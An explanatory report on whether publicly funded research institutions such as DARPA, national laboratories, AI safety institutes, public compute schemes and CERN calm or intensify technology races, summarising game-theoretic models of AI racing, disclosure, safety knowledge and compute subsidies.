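# Whether Publicly Funded Research Institutions Dampen or Feed Technology Races

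## What are public research institutions, and what would it mean to feed a technology race?

Public research institutions are bodies that do, fund or equip research mainly with government money, whoever runs them. They include nuclear weapons laboratories, military research agencies, institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) and centers that run shared supercomputers for university scientists. Many work on technologies that companies or countries are competing to develop, and the public money could either calm or intensify that competition.

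A public research institution could plausibly dampen a technology race or feed it. It can find out how to make a technology less dangerous and tell every competitor, so that each loses less time by being careful. It can also train the people and publish the methods that a new competitor needs, and its existence may convince a foreign government that it is falling behind. Sometimes one institution does both. The early tasks of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958 and now called DARPA, included missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. The detection work, Project Vela, later helped to monitor a test ban. *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* (Van Atta) describes both tasks as presidential priorities.

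### Five kinds of institution

The main kinds differ in who sets the goals, who does the work and who may use the results.

| Kind | Who sets the goals | Who does the work | Who may use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | A government department | Permanent staff, often a contractor's | The government; everyone, where the work is open |
| Defence research agency | The agency's managers, within a military mission | Companies and universities | The armed forces first, others later |
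| National AI institute | A ministry or science funder | Government staff or university groups | Officials, AI companies and readers of its publications |
| Public compute | The users, within the funder's conditions | The users | Whoever the conditions allow |
| International laboratory | The member states together | International staff and visiting scientists | Everyone, if the treaty requires publication |

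Los Alamos is a government laboratory that the United States set up in New Mexico in 1943 as part of the project to build the atomic bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab*, it designs and produces nuclear weapons and also works to counter nuclear threats. A private contractor employs about 13,200 of its 14,150 workers, and contractors run nearly all of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* argues that contractors can attract scientists who would not work for a government laboratory. According to a review that the Department of Energy (2015) published, the government still decides what work to do, and the contractor provides people, facilities and management.

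DARPA, a defence research agency, has no laboratories. Its programme managers look for promising ideas and pay companies and universities to pursue them. According to Van Atta, the agency's mission is to keep the United States ahead in military technology and to prevent surprises from its adversaries.

The label "national AI institute" covers two different kinds of organization. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before their release and gives away many of its testing tools. It is part of a government department and has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university-based institutes that do AI research and train people. NSF (2025) announced $100 million for five of these institutes and a central hub, in partnership with Capital One and Intel. In the announcement, the official performing the NSF director's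 duties spoke of "boosting U.S. competitiveness".

Public compute is computing power that governments pay for and allocate to chosen users. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) include vouchers for commercial cloud services as well as state-owned supercomputers, and found that academics remain the main users of many schemes. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to NSF. It does not fully fit the definition of a public institution, because Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution to its pilot at $30 million and the private contribution at $80 million.

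CERN is an international particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) has a council of member states approve the programme, rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN now has 25 full member states, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026).

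### What makes a contest a race

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology where being first, or staying ahead, brings a large extra reward. This definition draws on *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which discusses races between companies and adds that a race may have no finish line, so that competitors try to stay ahead. Several companies can work on the same technology without racing if being first or staying ahead brings no large extra reward. Latecomers can often copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes, and the paper concedes that the advantage of being first in AI may turn out to be weak.

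When the reward for winning is large, a developer stands to lose more by taking time for safety. If one developer cuts its safety tests and moves faster, its chance of winning rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to cut their tests too. They may all end up in the same order as before, with more dangerous products. Racing pressure is this incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead. An institution dampens a race if it lowers racing pressure and feeds the race if it raises that pressure. Competition does not always make products less safe. Drug companies also want to be first, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety.

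The distance between competitors also matters, but it affects leaders and laggards differently. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and mainly found that falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development. So a public institution that helps a laggard catch up could make the laggard more careful and the leader less so.

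Racing causes other problems besides haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that it promotes secrecy.

### Four things an institution could change

A public institution could affect a technology race by changing the pace of development, the share of effort that competitors spend on safety, the number of serious competitors, or the risk of disaster. These need not change together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats them separately in a model of competing AI companies. In some versions of the model, when more companies join, each puts a smaller share of its computing power into research, but the total risk of catastrophe goes up.

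Even counting the competitors takes some judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. Gan's baseline, by contrast, has three companies.

The outcomes can diverge, as in a hypothetical case where two companies are developing a new type of reactor. Each project has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, independently of the other, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. We can use this case to compare two public policies.

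| | Time to finish | Share of effort on safety | Competitors | Risk per project | Risk of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public institution | 10 years | 30% | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| A public laboratory publishes a better safety test | 8 years | 20% | 2 | 7% | 14% |
| The government funds a third company and sets a minimum for safety work | 11 years | 35% | 3 | 8% | 22% |

With the better safety test, the companies can hurry and cut their own safety work, and the total risk still falls. Adding the third company makes everyone slower and more careful, but it also adds another project that can go wrong. Someone who looked only at speed and safety budgets would rank the two policies in the wrong order. The test's benefit does depend on how much safety work the companies cut. If the cuts raised the risk per project to 11 percent, the total risk would be 21 percent, and the free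 test would have done harm.

### How an institution could dampen or feed a race

Askell and colleagues give a condition that helps to sort the possible channels. Let *p* be the probability, in a developer's eyes, that its rival will be careful. The developer's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Being careful pays when

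*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *a* = 8, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *d* = 4, carelessness yields 2 more than care whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust will help. If something lowers *c* to 7, care yields more as long as *p* is above two thirds, so trust can then determine which choice is better.

Shared safety knowledge, meaning findings that make a technology less dangerous at a given level of capability, raises *a* and *b* because a careful developer no longer has to do all the work itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that AI companies collaborate on safety research for much this reason. Competition law and trade secrets hinder such collaboration. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for what is now the AI Security Institute, proposed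 the institute as a trusted intermediary between companies and promised to make its work available to the world.

Verification affects *p*. A developer or country has more reason to hold back if it can check that others are doing so, and public institutions can build the instruments for checking and employ inspectors who are independent of the competitors. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that outsiders could not verify the results of most tests on the most advanced AI systems because the companies ran them in-house.

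A public institution could also shrink the prize for being first, which lowers *c*. If the crucial results are public, the winner has less to keep for itself. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of a coordinated industry.

A joint laboratory can also reduce duplicated work by running an experiment once, where competitors in a race would each run it themselves. Under CERN's convention, its laboratories must seek to avoid duplicating research in the member states. Reducing duplication looks like the weakest of the ways these institutions can dampen a race, since competitors can use what they save to go faster.

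Diffusion, the spread of capabilities to more actors through papers, software, models, equipment or people, can feed a race. The same publication that dampens a race by shrinking the winner's prize also helps followers catch up, and a leader with close followers has more to fear from a pause.

Subsidies can create new competitors, and a government can enter the race with its own project. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) gives the example of Falcon, a publicly owned language model from the United Arab Emirates. Sitaraman and Parek count the extra competition as a benefit because they worry about a few companies dominating the market. Its effect on racing pressure is more mixed, because each added rival might be careless. If each rival is careful with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are careful is 81 percent with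 two rivals and 59 percent with five.

Public programmes can also alarm rivals. A foreign government often cannot tell whether a laboratory is working on safety or capability and may assume the latter, which lowers *p* on its side. A large national effort such as the Genesis Mission, the US programme to apply AI to science at the national laboratories, could have this effect whatever its purpose.

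Finally, an institution that depends on a race for funding may lobby for the race to continue. Los Alamos, for example, needs enough work to keep almost 900 facilities in use, which would cost $39.1 billion to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) lists "mission creep" among the issues that such centres raise for Congress. This shows a motive to lobby, but is little evidence that institutions do so. DARPA has repeatedly given programmes away. It handed space research to the new civilian agency NASA, losing about half its staff, and later passed missile defence to the Army over the objections of some of its managers. This was probably easier because DARPA had no laboratories of its own to keep in work.

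### The problem of the counterfactual

Because races attract public money, it is hard to tell from history which of these channels matter. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces the agency's creation four months later to that launch. In the foreword to the UK institute's founding paper, the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Davies and Vipra report that advocates of public compute appeal to an "arms race" between states, and Sitaraman and Parek expect governments to want their own AI more as rivalries deepen. Large public institutions will therefore appear alongside fierce races whether they fed those races, calmed them or had no effect.

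Judging an institution's effect on a race requires knowing how the race would have gone without it, including how much of its work others would have done. The US armed services had their own research organisations before DARPA, and presumably they would have gone on developing missiles without it. DARPA's effect is the difference between what it did and what others would have done in its place. That difference may be small for missile defence and larger for test detection, which the services perhaps had less reason to pursue.

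The error can also make an institution look more effective than it is. Governments set up safety institutes where officials already worry about safety, and companies that volunteer for outside tests are probably more careful than most, so some of their good behaviour would have happened anyway.

The order of events alone is poor evidence that a laboratory fed a race, because a government that expects a race may build its laboratory first. Better evidence comes from cases where a laboratory was funded for reasons largely unrelated to the race, or where a rival's records show what its officials knew and why they acted.

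## What happens to a race when research findings are shared?

Public research institutions publish much of what they find, and competitors in a race can read it. They can learn from some findings how far their rivals have got, and use others to make the technology safer or more capable. Economists and political scientists have modelled all of these cases, and the effects they find depend heavily on how close the race is and how much the competitors mind losing to each other.

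### Knowledge of rivals' progress

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. This suggests that telling competitors the truth about each other would calm a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that it can do the opposite. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

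1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is capability minus safety.
4. If the winner chose a safety level of *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means capability matters a lot compared with skipping precautions, because skipping all of them adds at most 1 to a team's score.

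The first case is a race between two teams, with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, in which neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and winning is worth *s* more to it than losing. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. The cut therefore raises the team's expected payoff by *s*ε/2 and lowers it by ε/2. Since *s* is at most 1, the team never comes out ahead. Both teams choose complete safety, and there is no disaster.

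If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so they have little to lose by cutting safety. The chance of disaster averages 33 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the weaker team could at best tie, even if it dropped every precaution. The chance of disaster then averages 42 percent.

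These averages combine two opposite effects. Disclosure raises the chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are close and lowers it when they are far apart. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the chance is 25 percent when each team knows only its own and 80 percent when both are public. If they are 1.5 and 0.3, making them public lowers the chance from 25 percent to zero. With these settings, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduction in lopsided ones.

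Halving enmity lowers the 33 and 42 percent chances of disaster to 19 and 23 percent. If we also cut μ to 0.5, disclosure becomes the safer option, with a 67 percent chance of disaster against 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two in the original example, the chance of disaster is 60 percent even when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

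In this model, a race is always safest under total ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew which approaches would work. That is much less true now that companies can compare their systems on published evaluations.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this with a probability. In their version, a state that leads by *d* in performance (again capability minus safety) wins with probability

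1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and over 99 percent if *m* is 50.

In one model of a race between two states, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. With public capabilities, the danger comes from close races, where a state can win by giving up a little safety. If luck matters more, giving up a little safety helps much less, and both states quickly become more careful. With private capabilities, the danger comes from weak states that hope their rival is weak too. These states are usually well behind their rival, so a little more luck changes their incentives only slightly. As decisiveness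 falls, the public race therefore becomes safe faster than the private one.

In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, the switch happens at *m* = 6. Even above that point, disclosure may do little harm. When decisiveness is extreme, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose formulas give a 49 percent chance of disaster for these values whether capabilities are public or private.

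Nobody has a good way to measure decisiveness in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when a field is young and researchers do not know what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and American scientists were hiding their results. If they are right, public institutions can most safely reveal who is ahead when a field is young, although they also have the least to reveal then.

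Their historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that secrecy made worse. They contrast it with Sputnik, a public demonstration in a close race that spurred the United States to speed up work on its own satellite. But these were hardly separate races, since a modified intercontinental missile launched Sputnik. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned the Soviet count, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

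### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, competitors choose their safety level once. Real competitors can watch each other and respond, which makes information more useful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Further development by the leading firm risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits.

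Past a certain level of technology, each firm would rather stop as long as its rival stops too. If each can see perfectly what the other is doing, neither goes beyond this level, because either can end the race by stopping, and its rival will see this and stop too. But if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first lets the other pull ahead for a long time. When detection is slow enough, both may keep racing until there is a disaster.

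The outcome also depends on trust, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low enough, the firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, a small increase in detection speed can be worse than none, because each firm then loses little by waiting until the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes stable again only once detection is very fast.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Here too, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint.

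These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of information. A developer that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to hurry, while one that learns the rival has paused can pause too without losing ground. So an institution that helps competitors check each other's restraint is more likely to dampen a race than one that publishes a ranking. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since inspectors who confirm that a company has paused will probably also learn how far it had got.

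### Safety knowledge and risk compensation

Competitors may respond to shared safety knowledge by taking more risks, like the reactor companies that cut their own safety work once a better test was free. This is called risk compensation, and it can outweigh the benefit of the finding.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that want to deploy a military technology before they know how to make it safe. Each state's knowledge grows through three levels. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the third level, it can deploy without risk. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, and a state loses *e* if its rival wins.

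In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3, and one state has reached the second level while the other is still at the first. If the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states wait. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits while the leader deploys its weaker version. Below 17 percent, each state immediately deploys its most capable version.

Suppose a public laboratory finds a way to cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent and tells both states. The chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 percent to 17 percent, because the states no longer wait. If the laboratory cuts the risk further, to 8 percent, the chance of disaster falls to about 9 percent, which is still higher than before the laboratory started. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest stable outcome, so the increase does not come from a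 failure to coordinate.

Safety findings reduce caution less between bitter enemies, because states that badly want to beat each other will deploy even very dangerous versions of a technology anyway. The findings are therefore more likely to reduce the overall risk. This means that sharing safety knowledge may help most between the rivals who are least willing to do it.

Gan gets a milder result for AI companies. In his baseline, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 63 percent if the companies kept their pace. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66 percent. For improvements of various sizes, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

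The difference probably comes from what the competitors were doing beforehand. Gan's companies are already racing and adjust their speed a little at a time. The states in Stafford and colleagues' example are holding back because the technology is dangerous, and a safety improvement removes their reason to do so. Frontier AI companies, which release new models frequently, look more like Gan's companies. Fully autonomous weapons may be closer to Stafford and colleagues' example, since they note that major militaries have avoided fielding these weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. Even for AI companies, Gan's estimate could be too low, because he assumes the companies do not cut their own safety work in response.

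Safety research can also reduce the profit that firms give up by holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, disaster is possible only if capabilities pass a safety threshold, which moves forward at its own speed. Suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, and that the threshold moves at half of racing speed. Firms that stay within the threshold still get 10 percent growth. If racing beyond it brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by holding back whenever that risk is above 10 percent a year. If public research speeds up the threshold to three quarters of racing speed, they do better by holding back whenever the risk is above 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that faster safety progress favours restraint but does not guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race may still do so.

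How an institution's safety research affects a race depends on the kind of knowledge it produces. States may be tempted to go ahead with a reckless deployment if a finding makes it somewhat less risky, but a finding that lets developers go further without any serious risk gives them less reason to be reckless.

### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, proposes a deal in which the leader in a race shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up pursuing the most dangerous kind. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

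In their model, two states do AI research. Each discovery is useful in itself, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI", which greatly benefits whoever gets it first and harms the other. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both return to racing permanently.

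The deal holds only if the leader is ahead by the right amount. In the worked example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has such a good chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Which gaps work depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up without a deal, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap will work.

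The leader cannot reliably pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Once the laggard has fallen too far behind to compete, the leader has no reason to go on paying, and the laggard can see this coming. If the leader makes a single large payment instead, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Governments may dislike such a deal because it lasts only if they keep their rival strong.

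The nuclear precedent is encouraging but disputed. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also helped limit the number, and that critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency shares technical knowledge under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helps countries use it safely. A public institution could do something similar for AI.

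Deciding what to share would be harder. In the model, the discoveries that the leader shares are steps toward transformative AI, so the laggard keeps getting closer to it in absolute terms. There is also no obvious way to count discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might share everything it had found up to a certain date. They also find that the deal can work even if monitoring is imperfect, and that some small-scale cheating by the laggard might even help, because it makes the laggard more willing to sign.

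### Capability knowledge

In Gan's model, a race slows down if every company immediately publishes all its capability findings.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, they use half of it, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The companies would do best together under a common rule that set the share at 0.06 percent for all of them. The period would then last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25 percent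 instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

Delay is useful because it gives safety research more time. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, because they discount future profits by 0.25 percent a month. A racing company demands a much larger reduction:

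*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies (3) and *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent). The prize for commercial leadership is a share π (one half) of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps a company win it (0.075 per month). The first part of the formula is 0.75 percent, three times the discount rate, because each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second part is 7.5 percent and comes from the fear of losing the prize. The total is about 8.3 percent, so a racing company refuses a month's delay unless the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, that lowers it by about two percentage points.

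Full and instant publication removes both distortions. The second part disappears because every company works from the same findings, so none can get ahead. The first part shrinks to *r* because a company's extra research now moves the whole industry forward, but only a third as far as if all three companies had done the same. The company therefore bears a third of the extra danger that a joint effort would create and gains a third of the time it would save. Because the danger and the time saved shrink by the same factor, the company makes the same trade-off as the industry would under a common rule. If only the contest for the prize were removed and each company kept its findings to itself, the period would be 55 months and the risk 12 percent.

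Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal, but does not model them. The first is delay. With his value of κ, a company that is three months ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. A year's lead raises this to 55 percent. A short delay could still hide a large jump in capability, because in the racing scenario the second half of all the progress takes only about three months.

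Companies can also keep some research secret. The temptation is strongest when publication has slowed the race, because a company that secretly continues at full speed while the others have nearly stopped could get very far ahead. Somebody would have to check that companies were publishing everything, which might be as hard as directly enforcing a limit on the pace of research.

Foreign rivals may be the biggest problem. They could read everything that domestic companies publish while keeping their own findings secret. The domestic companies could not get ahead of one another, but they could still fall behind a foreign competitor, and the pressure to race would return. If the domestic companies shared their findings only with each other, they would need some way to keep foreign rivals from getting them.

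When a public laboratory publishes its own capability findings, companies can use them and still keep their own work secret, unlike under the full publication Gan describes. In his model, the prize depends only on who is ahead and by how much, so helping everyone arrive a month sooner would leave the incentive to race in place and allow a month less for safety research. To get the benefits of full publication, a government would have to persuade or require the companies themselves to publish.

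### Helping laggards to catch up

Public findings mainly help those who are behind, because the leader probably knows most of them already. Whether this is good or bad depends on how the laggards behave.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put pairs of people recruited online in this position, with each person playing a technology company. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback for someone who always played Unsafe was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the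 group.

In the planned test, people were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The more interesting results come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The clearest result is that participants copied their rivals. In a simple analysis, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, they were 1.8 times as high for a participant who had just played Safe in a level race. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, being one more step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by 34 percent, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was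 barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for participants' first choice. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to do so again.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recklessness spreads than that players who are behind are reckless. It also left out the danger to others that makes AI races worrying, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

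Still, if laggards do take more risks, helping them catch up should make them safer. This is hard to reconcile with models in which close races are the most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, shrinking a publicly known lead from 1.2 to 0.2 raised the chance of disaster from zero to 80 percent, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when decisiveness is high.

Stafford and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. In their model, a laggard that is very far behind gives up, because even reckless deployment is unlikely to succeed. A laggard that has a real chance and badly wants to avoid losing will gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. Closing the gap then lowers the risk, because the laggard can deploy the same technology more safely. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up before deploying, so closing the gap raises the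 risk.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up gains understanding, which lets it be careful without losing performance, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' older model it gains only speed, and each bit of safety reduces performance by as much as before. The experiment resembled the older model in that catching up did not make Unsafe development less risky. Participants could also recover half a step with a single reckless move, so few of them were hopelessly behind.

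If this is right, partial help may be the most dangerous kind. A public laboratory that publishes capability findings somewhat behind the frontier could bring competitors who had given up close enough to the leaders that they would take risks to catch up. It would do less harm if it also published what the leaders had learned about using those capabilities safely, because these competitors could then keep up without being less careful.

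## What happens when a government subsidises competitors or enters the race itself?

A government that wants to influence a race can pay for some of what competitors need or develop the technology itself. Competitors can spend a subsidy on safety work or on speed, so it can lower or raise the risk of disaster.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each competitor buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. A competitor's performance is

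*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

and its safety is

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ).

- *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute that go to performance and to safety.
- β is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. α does the same job for safety.
- *B* and *A* are how productive the competitor is at improving performance and safety.
- θ is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves *s* unless the competitor does more safety work. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

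Safety *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a competitor with an *s* of 9 has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A competitor's probability of winning is its own *p* divided by the sum of everyone's *p*. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every competitor loses *d*. Each unit of compute costs *r*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

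*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) · *X*ₛ^α · *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

If a competitor multiplies both amounts of compute by *c*, it multiplies *s* by *c*^(α − θβ). Increasing both amounts in proportion therefore makes the competitor safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. If α = β = 0.5, for example, the threshold is θ = 1, and quadrupling both amounts multiplies *s* by about 1.41 when θ is 0.5 and by 0.5 when θ is 2.

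These figures show returns to scale rather than an equilibrium, because competitors may also divide their compute differently when its price changes. The direction of the effect is the same in equilibrium, though. In this model, the amount of money that identical competitors want to spend on each purpose depends on how safe they are, but not separately on the price of compute. If the price fell to a quarter and safety stayed the same, they would spend the same money and get four times as much compute for both purposes. But that would change *s*, so safety moves in the direction that the returns to scale imply, though less far, because competitors adjust their spending as it moves. A higher compute price therefore raises safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β.

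Suppose that two identical competitors each start with a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, for a total of 19 percent, and that *d* is a tenth of the prize. If the price of compute falls by three quarters, the total risk in equilibrium falls to about 15 percent when θ is 0.5 and rises to about 24 percent when θ is 2.

Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it is low where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars. They also cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as model size increased. This result is weak evidence about systems that could escape human control, because keeping such systems under control is a different problem from making a chatbot polite.

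### Backing one competitor

A government can also give the discount to only one competitor. The next table continues the example with θ = 2.

| Who gets a discount | Price they pay | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 19% |
| Both competitors | 30% | 23% |
| One competitor | 30% | 20% |
| One competitor | 0.6% | 18% |
| One competitor | 0.01% | 13% |

A moderate discount on compute for one competitor slightly raises the risk of disaster. The favoured competitor improves its performance, which makes safety harder, and its rival is still close enough to be a threat. Only an enormous discount makes the race safer than it was before the discount. By then the rival can hardly compete, so the favoured competitor can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the chance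 of disaster as small as one likes, provided that the competitors lose something when a disaster happens.

This result depends on a prize of fixed size. A company that would also earn more from a more advanced AI has a reason to keep improving it even without rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a monopolist stops only when further development would raise its profits at a lower percentage rate than the rate of disaster. Competing companies never stop earlier than that, but the monopolist may still stop too late for everyone else, because it counts only its own losses.

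If a government cannot afford an overwhelming subsidy, it has to decide whom to help. Jensen and colleagues looked at a race where one competitor is twice as productive as the other at improving performance and the subsidised competitor pays half price. When the trade-off between safety and performance is weak and any competitor can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the less productive one to neglect it. With a stronger trade-off, subsidising the more productive competitor is better, because closing the gap would put more pressure on it. With a very strong trade-off, subsidising neither is best in their example.

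Subsidising the more careful competitor can backfire, because a reckless rival may cut its own safety work to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the cut. If the reckless competitor gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure, and the careful one sacrifices less safety in response. Jensen and colleagues find that this often happens when the more careful competitor is the one that thinks a disaster would be worse.

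If the more careful of two competitors is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, whether it is the better one to subsidise depends on how much their views differ. A competitor that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend its subsidy on performance rather than safety, so it is better to subsidise its rival, at least if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two hold similar views, subsidising the more careful one may do more harm than subsidising the other. If any competitor can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful one may not be better even when their views differ greatly.

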